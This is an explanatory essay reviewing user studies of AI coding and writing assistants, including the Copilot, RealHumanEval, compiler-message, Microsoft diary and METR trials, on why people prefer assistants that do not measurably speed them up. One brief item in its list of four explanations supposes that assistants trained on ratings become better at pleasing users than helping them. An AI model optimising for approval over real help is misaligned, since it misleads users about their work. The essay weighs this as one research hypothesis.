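# Why people prefer AI assistants that do not measurably help them: preference and effectiveness in user studies of language models

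## What preference and effectiveness mean in a user study

In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) had 24 programmers each write two short Python programs, one with GitHub Copilot (an AI tool that suggests code as a person types) and one with ordinary code completion. Afterwards, 19 of them said they preferred Copilot, although it had not reliably made them faster or more successful.

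Copilot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text, including code. Such assistants complete code in an editor, answer questions in a chat window or, more recently, work through whole tasks as "agents" while the user does something else. To find out how much they help, researchers run user studies. They recruit people, give them tasks with and without the assistant, and record both how the work went and what the participants thought of it. Participants' opinions often don't match their performance. In several studies, people liked an assistant that didn't improve their speed, accuracy or learning, or even made it worse.

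Preference means what a user chooses, rates highly or says they want to keep using. Effectiveness means how well the user does on the task with the assistant, which researchers measure by time, correctness, tasks completed or a later test score. A self-estimate is the user's judgement of how much the assistant helped or how well they did. There is a preference-performance gap when users prefer one option, or think they did better with it, but did not measurably do better with it.

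AI assistants may still be useful, and many of the studies that found no benefit used tools that are now several generations old. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that pushed hard for adoption, developers' output rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level, on a single measure of activity and in close to ideal conditions. It is still unclear why how much people like an assistant so often fails to match its measured benefit.

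### Three findings that sound alike

Discussions of the gap between preference and effectiveness tend to conflate three findings, which I will call preference without gain, reversed ranking and overestimated gain.

Preference without gain means that people prefer having an assistant to having none, even though researchers measure no improvement. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a case outside programming. In the study, 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide a real $7,200 donation among charities. Participants preferred the discussions facilitated by a language model, but facilitation produced no statistically significant increase in agreement.

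A reversed ranking occurs when people rate assistant A above assistant B although B helps at least as much. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested programmers with several models, including a smaller and a larger CodeLlama model. Participants rated the smaller model 4.19 out of 10 for helpfulness and the larger one 3.3, but in the chat version, people with the larger model finished tasks about 23 percent faster.

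Users overestimate a gain when they report a larger one than the study measured. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the research organisation METR in which developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20 percent, when it had added 19 percent. Users can also underestimate a gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier Copilot trial whose participants estimated their productivity gain at about 35 percent but finished 56 percent faster.

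An invented case shows that each finding can occur alone. Ana writes a weekly report that takes her 60 minutes unaided.

- With assistant A the report still takes 60 minutes. Ana knows this, finds the work less tiring and keeps A. She has a preference without a gain, and she has misjudged nothing.
- With A the report takes 50 minutes and with B it takes 40. Ana estimates both times correctly but rates A higher because she likes its tone. Her ranking is reversed, though either assistant really does beat working alone.
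- A is the only assistant she has, and the report takes 50 minutes. Ana thinks it took 40. She is right to prefer A to nothing and wrong about how much it saves.

So evidence that people misjudge their time does little to explain Ana's choice in the first case. A preference for A over no assistant is also weak evidence of whether she would pick the better of two assistants.

### Measures of preference

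Most of this research relies on self-reports, such as surveys and interviews. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviewed 39 studies and found that 35 used self-reports, while 12 measured completion time.

The simplest way to measure preference is to ask people which option they would rather use. Their answer shows which one they prefer, but not how strongly or why. What people say they would choose can also differ from what they do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one sample whether they would do a set of simple tasks alone or with AI, and participants chose AI for 33 percent of the tasks. A separate sample did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it on 47 percent.

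A helpfulness rating records how helpful a person found an assistant, but people use the scale differently, and someone who has used only one assistant has no other to compare it with. Ratings also combine speed, tone, effort and trust into one number.

Acceptance rate is the share of an assistant's code suggestions that the programmer accepts. Companies like it because they can collect it from software logs at almost no cost. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the measure is shortsighted, because programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it, and sometimes reject one by accident. Their participants were also three to ten times more likely to accept a suggestion they had requested, so the rate depends partly on how often the tool makes suggestions unasked. The nearest equivalent for chat is how often users copy code from a reply, which misses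 users who read an answer, understand it and type their own version.

Willingness to pay measures what people would give up to keep the tool. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median participant said they would sacrifice 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence because nobody had to pay, some people offered more than their entire estimated wage, and the employer gets most of the value of a work tool.

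### Measures of effectiveness

Time to completion is the most common performance measure in the studies that Mohamed and colleagues reviewed, but it does not capture the quality of the result or the effort behind it. People who never finish have no completion time, so an average over finishers can make a tool look better than it is when more people failed with it. Agents also make time harder to measure. Developers in METR's (2026) follow-up to its 2025 trial said they often worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to report.

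Researchers measure correctness by running the finished code against a set of tests and counting how many it passes. Code can pass every test and still be insecure, or so hard to read that the next programmer has to rewrite it.

The number of tasks completed combines speed with success, but it is coarse in a short session. Participants in the RealHumanEval study had 35 minutes and completed 3.6 tasks on average, so an assistant could save a minute on each without adding a whole task to the count. The number is also easy to inflate in a workplace. Becker and colleagues note that developers with AI may split the same work into smaller pieces, so the researchers fixed their list of tasks before deciding which ones would allow AI.

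A later unaided score comes from a test that people take without the assistant, sometimes days after using it. It is the best of these measures for assessing learning, but it doesn't show how well someone performs with the assistant, which matters more for many jobs.

Researchers often report the overall benefit as uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity. Its size depends on which tasks they count. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it, and uplift in the value of their work. Under simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value lies between the other two. Timing only the old tasks understates it by missing the benefit of switching to work that AI speeds up, while timing only the new tasks overstates it by including work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

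### Comparing with what would have happened

Every claim that an assistant helped depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened on the same task without it. Users never see that outcome. Someone who finishes a program in 40 minutes with AI doesn't know what they would have written alone, and they can't find out by doing the task again, because by then they know the answer.

Researchers get around this by comparing averages. With random assignment, chance decides which people or tasks get the assistant, so any differences in skill, difficulty or enthusiasm between the two groups are due to luck. Becker and colleagues used a simulated coin flip to assign nearly all of their 246 tasks. Without random assignment, keen users might use the assistant for the tasks that suit it best, and the comparison would mix the assistant's effect with the effect of those choices. This distortion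 is called a selection effect, and it can also arise before assignment if certain people or tasks never reach the study.

In a within-subjects design, each person tries every condition. Differences in skill largely cancel out, and participants can choose directly between the conditions at the end. But practice carries over from one condition to the next, so researchers usually change the task and vary the order. The Copilot study did both, so no participant did the same task both with and without Copilot.

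In a between-subjects design, each person gets only one condition. Practice on one condition cannot affect another, but the researchers need more people, and no participant can compare conditions. The larger CodeLlama model got its low rating in such a design, from people who had not tried the smaller one. Yu and colleagues chose this design because people who have just said they would work alone may feel bound to do so. This meant they could compare group averages but could not identify which individuals had misjudged themselves. Etsenake and Nagappan (2024), in *Understanding the Human-LLM Dynamic*, a survey of 88 papers, recommend between-subjects designs for completion time and learning tests, and accept either design for counting completed tasks.

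A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The method used to calculate a 95 percent interval would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. In METR's 2025 trial, the estimated slowdown was 19 percent, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent, so zero lay just outside it. In the follow-up, developers who returned from that trial took 18 percent less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Because that interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant, but it would be a mistake to read it as "no effect" when the interval also includes a large saving.

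Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size. When researchers compare each group with itself, as Parisi and colleagues did, they need roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² groups. Here d is the size of the effect relative to how much the differences vary between groups, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. Halving the effect quadruples the number of groups needed. An effect of 0.35 requires 65 groups, and an effect of 0.19 requires 218. Parisi and colleagues aimed to detect effects of those two sizes, with 68 groups in their first study and 225 in their second. But they also set a stricter threshold because they were making several comparisons. By the same formula, this lowers their power to nearer 70 percent than 80, so they could have missed a small real improvement in agreement.

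### Four explanations

Four explanations compete to account for the gap, although more than one can be true of the same study.

1. Users misjudge their own performance: they cannot see the counterfactual, so they judge by how quick and easy the work felt, and that feeling is a poor guide to time, correctness or learning.
2. Users gain things the studies do not measure, such as less effort, a way into unfamiliar work or the chance to attempt something they would otherwise have skipped, and their preference is a reasonable response to those gains.
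3. The studies are unable to detect real gains, because they have too few participants, use short or unsuitable tasks, or lose the very people and tasks that benefit most.
4. Developers train assistants to win approval, using signals such as ratings and accepted suggestions, so the assistants become better at pleasing users than at helping them wherever the two diverge.

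## The programming studies that found the gap

Much of the early evidence for a preference-performance gap comes from four studies of programmers, published between 2022 and 2024. Participants used Codex, CodeLlama, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models have long since surpassed all of these, so the results are outdated as a guide to what assistants can do.

The programming studies that found the gap became outdated quickly. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students who already used Copilot every week try it alongside OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs code on its own. With the agent, correctness was on average 35 percent higher and participants spent about half as much of their own time. That was in spring 2025, and the agent's model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is itself old now. Participants still thought their satisfaction and their understanding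 of the agent's output could be better. The older studies are still useful evidence of how people judge help they have just received, which may change more slowly than the models do.

### Copilot against ordinary code completion

Vaithilingam and colleagues compared Copilot with Intellisense, the editor's built-in completion tool. Intellisense lists valid next words or symbols to choose from, while Copilot could write many lines at once. At the time, Copilot ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code from 54 million GitHub repositories. On a standard set of Python problems, Codex solved 29 percent with one try at each and about 70 percent with 100 tries. A programmer who accepted its first suggestion for a similar problem would usually have to fix it.

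Nearly all of the 24 participants were students, and all but one had programmed for at least two years. Each did one task with Copilot and one with Intellisense, with up to 20 minutes for each. The easy task was to delete two columns from a data file, the medium one was to collect every link on a web page, and the hard one was to draw a sales chart to an exact specification. Eight people did each task with each tool. Participants could search the web with either tool, so Copilot was compared with Intellisense plus a search engine.

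| Task | Finished with Copilot | Finished with Intellisense | Mean time, Copilot | Mean time, Intellisense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6:11 | 7:01 |
| Medium | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 11:56 | 11:44 |
| Hard | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 11:06 | 13:36 |
| All | 19 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 9:18 | 10:23 |

Copilot users failed five times and Intellisense users twice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Copilot users were about a minute faster on average, but if the two tools were equally fast, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time (p = 0.53). These averages include only finished tasks. If every unfinished session is counted as 20 minutes, the averages differ by less than half a minute.

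The participants' opinions were much more one-sided. Of the 24, 19 preferred Copilot and 23 said it was more helpful. On average, they rated the helpfulness of its code at 6.16 out of 7, against 4.45 for Intellisense's suggestions, a difference far too large to put down to chance. But only 10 felt more confident in Copilot's code than in Intellisense's, so at least nine people preferred Copilot without having more confidence in its code.

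Participants valued Copilot because it gave them a starting point instead of an empty file, and one said that even incorrect code "can point me in the right direction for completing the task". Several used it in place of a web search, particularly for routine code that they always had to look up. It wrote almost the whole program for four participants, and seven volunteered that it could save them time.

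Copilot could also slow participants down. The researchers reviewed recordings of the five failed Copilot sessions and traced three of the failures to incorrect code from Copilot. Those three participants noticed that something was wrong but underestimated how long it would take to fix. One of them was collecting links from a web page, and Copilot suggested using a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. Writing a pattern that does this correctly is very hard, and it is better to use a tool that parses the structure of the page. The participant kept Copilot's approach and was still repairing the pattern when the 20 minutes ran out. The other two Copilot failures and both Intellisense failures came from inexperience with the programming libraries or the editor's debugging features.

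Even people who finished had trouble with code they hadn't written. Twelve said it was hard to understand or change, and seven said they would rather delete a faulty suggestion and start again than try to fix it. The researchers also counted eight times when someone relied too heavily on Copilot. One participant accepted a block of code without being sure what it did, intending to work it out later.

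Vaithilingam and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that participants used the time they saved in getting code to debug it. Copilot produces code faster than a person can find it online, but other people have usually checked and discussed the code on a site such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The recordings support this explanation for the three failures, but for the other participants it is an inference that the researchers call only plausible. They also noticed that three of the people who finished the hard task with Copilot had broken it into small steps and prompted for each one, so some of the debugging may have come from not yet knowing how to use the tool.

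With so few participants, a finding of no gain may not hold up. Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, also gave Python tasks to 24 programmers, with Copilot and with a chat tool built on GPT-3, and found significant gains in productivity.

### Seven models and one reversed pair

Each participant in the Copilot study compared one AI tool with a much simpler one. Mozannar and colleagues wanted to know whether the models programmers like best also speed them up most. They had 243 people, four-fifths of them students, program with one of seven models or with none. Three of the models completed code in the editor and the other four answered questions in a chat window. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which they added after that model came out. The control group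 had 39 people and the others had roughly 25 to 35 each.

The 17 tasks were algorithm puzzles, data manipulation, and changes to existing code. Participants could not search the web. The model received the task description only if the participant typed it in, because a real assistant has no advance information about what its user is trying to do.

People in the control group averaged 400 seconds per task. The table shows each model's difference from that average and three measures of preference. The time difference pools the model's autocomplete and chat versions.

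| Model | Time per task against control | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 s less (p = 0.04) | 15% | 35% | 5.09 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 s less (p = 0.12) | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 s more | 9% | 29% | 4.19 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 s less (p = 0.10) | – | – | 6.9 |

Only the reduction in time with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks that people completed. The effect on speed also varied widely by kind of task. People with a model were about 26 percent faster than the control group at manipulating data and 17 percent faster at changing existing code, but 11 percent slower at algorithm puzzles. At the end of the session, people gave the assistant a single rating that covered all their tasks.

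From these results, Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance. That is a broad conclusion to draw from so few models. Programmers worked faster with GPT-3.5 than with either CodeLlama model, and GPT-3.5 also ranked higher on every measure of preference. So in two of the three possible pairs, the preferred model was also the faster one. The exception is the pair of CodeLlama models. People worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller model, but it ranked lower on all three measures of preference. However, the differences between the two in acceptance rate (p = 0.19) and copying were not significant.

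Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. Of the autocomplete users who suggested improvements, 54 percent complained that it lacked context, compared with 32 percent for CodeLlama-7b and 28 percent for GPT-3.5. Its suggestions were often unrelated to the code above them, and some were in the wrong programming language. In the chat version, the problem was slow replies. CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as the other two models, and six people mentioned the delay, compared with two for CodeLlama-7b and one for GPT-3.5. One participant said that it was sometimes faster to work from memory. The delay did not significantly affect measured performance.

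These seem like fair complaints. A stray suggestion in the wrong language takes almost no time to reject, so it barely affects completion times, but it is still irritating. When participants had explicitly asked for a suggestion, they seemed to accept CodeLlama-34b's more readily than CodeLlama-7b's, and the suggestions they accepted from the larger model stayed in their code longer. Its low overall acceptance rate may be due in good part to suggestions that nobody wanted at that moment.

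Some evidence also suggests that participants judged their own performance fairly accurately. In the closing questionnaire, they rated their success from 1 to 20. The average was 6.5 for CodeLlama-7b autocomplete, 7.4 for CodeLlama-7b chat, 7.6 with no model, about 8.0 for both versions of CodeLlama-34b, and a little over 9 with GPT-3.5. The differences are small and the researchers do not report testing them, but the groups rank in the same order as they do by completion time. People using CodeLlama-34b for autocomplete also reported more frustration than any other group, 13.5 out of 20 against 9.6 in the control group. They appear to have had a reasonable idea of how the session went and to have rated the assistant lower because it was annoying.

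In a second mismatch, participants rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although people using the same model performed about equally well with either. Interruptions may again partly explain this. Autocomplete users said that frequent suggestions disturbed their train of thought, whereas a chat model replies only when asked. As with the two CodeLlama models, no participant had tried both forms.

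Benchmark scores were better at predicting the order of the models, but not the size of the differences between them. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85 percent higher than the chat version of CodeLlama-34b on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, but people using it were only about 8 percent faster, with a confidence interval from 11 percent slower to 25 percent faster.

### Error messages that include the answer

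Faulty code accounted for much of the lost time in the Copilot study. *Not the Silver Bullet* (Santos and Becker, 2024) tested help that was always correct and still found little benefit.

The study tested compiler error messages, which are notoriously hard for beginners to read. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run, and prints an error message when it cannot do so. In January 2024, 106 students in the second semester of an introductory course each repaired six short C programs. Each program came with one of three kinds of message: the original from GCC, a widely used compiler; an explanation Santos wrote by hand; or the GCC message followed by an explanation from GPT-4. Each student saw each kind twice, and the researchers randomised which programs went with which messages.

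The researchers generated GPT-4's explanations beforehand, so students did not have to wait the 16 to 30 seconds a live answer would have taken. None of the explanations contained a major error, and each ended with a complete, corrected copy of the program. The table shows how the median repair time changed relative to the plain GCC message.

| Error in the program | Handwritten message | GPT-4 explanation |
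|---|---|---|
| Wrong syntax for defining a constant | 44 s faster | no significant difference |
| Reserved word used as a name | 63 s faster | 29 s faster |
| Missing parameter | no significant difference | 15 s slower |
| Missing curly brace | 122 s faster | no significant difference |
| Constant changed after definition | 53 s faster | no significant difference |
| Two sides of an assignment swapped | no significant difference | no significant difference |

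GPT-4's explanations helped with one program, hurt with another and made no detectable difference to the other four. For the program with the missing brace, the median time was 51 seconds lower with GPT-4, but times varied too much for the researchers to rule out chance.

After each program, students rated how far they agreed with four statements, such as that the message was easy to understand and that it had helped them fix the code. On a scale from -2 to +2, they rated GPT-4's explanations 0.69 points above the GCC messages, and the handwritten ones 1.27 points above. The handwritten messages received the highest ratings and also made students fastest, so the gap between preference, as measured by these ratings, and performance appeared only in the comparison of GPT-4 with GCC.

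The handwritten and GPT-4 messages proposed equivalent fixes, so they must have differed mostly in presentation. Students judged the handwritten messages to be the right length in 88 percent of their responses, while their opinions of GPT-4's messages ranged from much too short to much too long. Santos and Becker conclude that a message's usability depends on more than whether it contains the solution. They also draw on an argument from automation research that tools which produce work for people turn them from active producers into passive evaluators, who then understand the problem less fully.

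They also admit the simpler possibility that some students may have read only the GCC message that began every GPT-4 explanation. This would account for the similar times, but not for the higher ratings. The comparison with the handwritten messages is also biased, because the person who wrote them had prepared the debugging tasks.

*A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1* describes a much larger randomised trial, with 8,762 students in a free online programming course, that did find a benefit. Students who received messages generated by a GPT model were 23.1 percent less likely to repeat an error on their next attempt than students who got the standard ones, and they needed 34.8 percent fewer additional attempts to resolve it. This does not flatly contradict Santos and Becker, who measured time, because a student who spends a minute on a long explanation and then gets the program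 right at once has used fewer attempts but not necessarily less time. Still, the trial makes it hard to argue that such explanations are useless to beginners in general.

*Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) later found a similar mismatch between ratings and performance. Its 103 participants, recruited online, each had up to three attempts to repair one faulty Python program. Some saw the standard error message, some a concise rewrite with a hint, and some a longer rewrite that explained the likely cause. People rated the concise version as easier to follow and less mentally demanding than the standard message. Neither rewrite led to a statistically significant improvement in how many people fixed the program or how long they took.

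The raw figures look better than that suggests, at least for the more skilled participants, of whom 68 percent fixed the program with the standard message, 82 percent with the concise rewrite and 90 percent with the longer one. Among less skilled participants, who were supposed to benefit most from the longer version, the rates were 46, 54 and 42 percent. With only 103 people across three messages and two skill levels, the study is too small to show whether these differences are real. Moraru and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was already old by 2026, so despite its date the study does not test current assistants.

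### Three weeks of ordinary work

All of these experiments used short, artificial tasks. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) instead followed Microsoft engineers in their normal jobs for three weeks in summer 2023. It randomly assigned engineers with little or no Copilot experience either to start using it or to join a control group that avoided AI coding tools. A third group already used Copilot and continued to do so. Of the 228 eligible people who enrolled, 106 filled in at least one daily diary, completed the final survey and followed their instructions: 35 new users, 29 in the control group and 42 existing users.

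The new users' average agreement with the statement "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and their agreement that such tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Both changes were highly statistically significant. Agreement that the tools generate correct code rose only from 2.71 to 3.0, which was just short of statistical significance, and trust did not change measurably.

Butler and colleagues compared these opinions with logs of the developers' activity during the six weeks before the trial and the three weeks of the trial. They measured code changes, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), how long pull requests stayed open, and the time developers spent on development, email and builds. For each measure, they subtracted the change in the control group from the change among the new users, so that a busy month for the whole company would not look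 like an effect of Copilot (a difference-in-differences comparison). None of the six differences was statistically significant, and no p-value was below 0.5.

These logs measure activity rather than effectiveness. Fewer minutes in the development environment could mean that a developer finished early or spent the day in meetings, and more code is not necessarily better code. The trial did not time fixed tasks or test whether the work was correct, so a developer could have become noticeably better at the job without any of the six measures changing.

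The researchers also tested changes in opinion less strictly than changes in activity. They compared each person's beliefs before and after the trial, without subtracting the change in the control group. Beliefs can change over three weeks for other reasons. For instance, both groups became more convinced that they had a unique set of technical skills, by about 0.24 points, and Copilot cannot have caused the change in the control group. But liking rose by 0.89 points among the new users, nearly four times as much, so these other reasons are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

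In the initial survey, before the trial, 86 percent of people with real experience of Copilot thought AI coding tools were useful, compared with 44 percent of those without. This could be a selection effect, with people who already expected the tools to be useful being more likely to try them. The trial helps address this problem because the researchers decided who started using Copilot, and opinions still improved.

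The diaries were more mixed than the averages. People liked having Copilot write documentation, comments and repetitive code, and many used it in place of web searches. Others complained about code that looked right but wasn't, and about having to check everything. "It slows me down and gets in the way," one engineer wrote. According to the abstract, 84 percent of participants reported positive changes in their daily work, but in the body of the paper the figure is a share of 129 coded remarks, so someone who made several positive remarks was counted several times.

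Butler and colleagues offer several reasons why logged activity stayed flat. Three weeks may be too short to learn the tool, and in other Microsoft research they cite, users took about 11 weeks to report being more productive. Many participants did little coding during the trial because of planning, on-call duty or holidays, and people with access to AI mentioned using it in only 56 percent of their diaries. Such limited use would shrink any real effect. A quarter of the group that was supposed to start using AI reported never doing so, and a quarter of the control group had tried it. Excluding these people may have left the groups too small to show a change. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which pools experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, reports a 26 percent increase from a code-completion assistant, with a standard error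 of about 10 points.

### How the four results differ

The Copilot study is the clearest case, because people given a direct choice preferred Copilot even though they had done no better with it. The error-message study is another case if GPT-4 is compared with GCC, though it measured preference by ratings rather than by a choice. The Microsoft trial is a weaker example. New users' opinions improved and their logged activity did not, but the trial did not measure how well they did their work.

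Only Mozannar and colleagues found a reversed ranking, and it involved one pair of models. Santos and Becker's students ranked three options and put the most effective one first. Their study also shows why the choice of comparison matters. A company that asked those students only whether they liked GPT-4's explanations would have heard that they did, and might never have learned that they preferred a set of handwritten messages and worked faster with them.

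None of the four studies can establish that users overestimated a gain, because none reports asking people how much time they had saved. Seven participants in the Copilot study said that it could save time, and saving time or being more productive was the most common theme when Microsoft's engineers described how AI had changed their work. Neither result gives an estimate that could be compared with measured times. The closest measure to a numerical self-estimate is the success rating that Mozannar and colleagues collected, which roughly followed performance.

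In the studies that asked about trust or confidence, people liked the assistant much more than they trusted it. Fewer than half of the Copilot participants felt more confident in its code, and the Microsoft engineers grew fonder of the tool without coming to trust it more. One of those engineers wrote that some suggestions "led me down the wrong path" but was still glad to have them because they prompted a different way of thinking. People who say this know that the assistant makes mistakes, but they may still misjudge how long the mistakes take to fix, as three of the Copilot participants did. To find out how common that is, researchers have to ask for an estimate in minutes or percentages and compare it with the measured time.

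## First explanation: users misjudge how much time they saved

The first explanation is that people want to keep an assistant that doesn't make them faster because they believe it does. METR's 2025 trial is the best evidence for this, because Becker and colleagues asked developers how much time AI had saved them and also measured how long their work took.

### The METR trial

The 16 developers knew their projects well. On average, they had contributed to their repository (the shared store of a project's code) for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The repositories were mature, averaged about 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

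Each developer listed real work they wanted to do, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split longer jobs into pieces of about two hours where they could. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. The developers recorded their screens and logged the time they actively spent on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

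They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

| | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

The experts had a detailed description of the trial and a cash incentive to be accurate, but they were further off than the developers. So people can make this mistake without having done the tasks with AI themselves.

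The estimate after the study came from one question in an exit survey, which asked how much AI had changed the time it took to complete the issues. Developers entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 if twice as slow. The exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task. Each developer was therefore summarizing from memory about 15 tasks done over weeks, some with AI and some without.

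### A mistake about the counterfactual

Suppose a task takes 119 minutes with AI and, according to the trial's main estimate, would have taken 100 minutes without it. A developer who believes AI cut the time by 20 percent thinks the task would have taken 119 / 0.8, or about 149 minutes, without AI. They think they saved about 30 minutes, when they lost 19. Even if they logged the 119 minutes correctly, their estimate of the time without AI is about 49 minutes too high.

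The developers' forecasts show how this could happen. The trial's tasks took two hours on average. Before any adjustment for difficulty, tasks with AI allowed took 34 percent longer than the others. The rough averages in the last column follow from these two figures.

| | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI | Actual time, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done without AI | 106 min | 82 min | 100 min |
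| Tasks with AI allowed | 116 min | 87 min | 135 min |

Developers forecast fairly accurately how long tasks would take without AI, but greatly underestimated how long they would take with it. By the end of the study, they could see from their logs that tasks with AI had taken longer than they had forecast even for working without it. For AI to have saved them 20 percent of their time, as they still believed, those tasks would have had to take about 169 minutes without it, but they had forecast 116.

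When a task overruns, a developer can blame the tool or conclude that the task was harder than it looked, and programming tasks often are. Task times also varied so much that nobody could notice a 19 percent difference just by looking over 15 tasks. This explains why experience didn't correct the developers' belief that the tool saved them time, but not why they believed it in the first place.

The developers were much better at comparing tasks. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. They had a fair idea of which tasks AI would help with more, but they expected it to save time on some tasks where it slowed them down.

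### How METR estimated the slowdown

A simple comparison of averages would have exaggerated the slowdown, because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by developers' unaided forecasts. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but Becker and colleagues corrected for it with this equation:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The constant α sets the baseline, δ measures how closely actual times followed the forecasts, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The number of interest is β, the difference AI made to the logarithm of the time among tasks with the same forecast. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so an extra 10 minutes on a 50-minute task counts the same as an extra 40 minutes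 on a 200-minute task.

To convert β into a percentage, the researchers calculated e^β − 1. A 19 percent slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174. The interval from 2 to 39 percent implies a standard error of about 0.08, since 0.174 plus or minus 1.96 × 0.08 gives roughly 0.02 and 0.33, which convert to 2 and 39 percent. Using the forecast in this way does not bias the result, because developers made it before they knew whether they could use AI.

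The trial is stronger evidence that developers misjudged their time savings than that AI slowed them down. Even if AI had made no difference to working time, developers who reported a 20 percent saving would still have been wrong.

### Where the extra time went

METR paid people to label what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, at a resolution of about 10 seconds. It kept 84 hours after discarding faulty recordings and those that disagreed with the logged times. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often.

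When AI was allowed, developers spent about 9 percent of their task time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4 percent waiting. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes. One reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand.

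These percentages may understate the problem. In *Not So Fast* (2025), Newman notes that shorter recordings were cheaper to label, so the labelled set leaves out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns.

Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it where it cost them time.
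- They already knew their repositories very well, which left less for AI to add.
- The repositories were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such surroundings.
- AI output was often unusable.
- The models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as which odd-looking line was there to support old data.

The evidence was unclear for ten of the others and pointed against the remaining six, which included cheating, outdated models and the choice of statistical method. The researchers call this analysis speculative, because 246 tasks are too few to test so many possibilities separately.

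Optimism belongs on the list because developers could have chosen not to use AI. If they had noticed that it was slowing them down and cared only about speed, they would have stopped using it, and it could not have slowed them down much on average. But they may also have cared about other things. After the study, 69 percent kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudged productivity is the only reason.

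### Objections to the trial

Developers logged their own times, so a bias in the logs could have produced the slowdown. METR checked this on the tasks that had recordings. The slowdown was 25 percent when measured by total recording length and 24 percent when measured by logged time.

The study had only sixteen developers, and a quarter of them were not slower with AI. The main confidence interval was calculated as if the 246 tasks were largely independent, although tasks done by the same developer may be similar. When the researchers allowed for this by resampling developers and then tasks within each developer, the interval became somewhat wider and may include zero.

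The choice of repositories limits how far the slowdown generalises. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and several found AI valuable for unfamiliar ones. One said a first attempt at Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) would have taken three more hours without it. Becker and colleagues expect that AI could save substantial time on new projects or in unfamiliar code. But the developers' familiarity with their projects makes their misjudgement harder to explain. People who have made 1,500 changes to a project should be unusually good at judging how long the next one would take without AI, and their forecasts for such work suggest that they were.

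A more serious objection is that only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93 percent had used language models in some form. However, AI slowed developers who had used Cursor about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours on Cursor appeared to be about 25 percent faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported making a mistake in the survey and having had more than 100 hours. Adding that person's tasks brings the estimated speedup for highly experienced users to about zero, but two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

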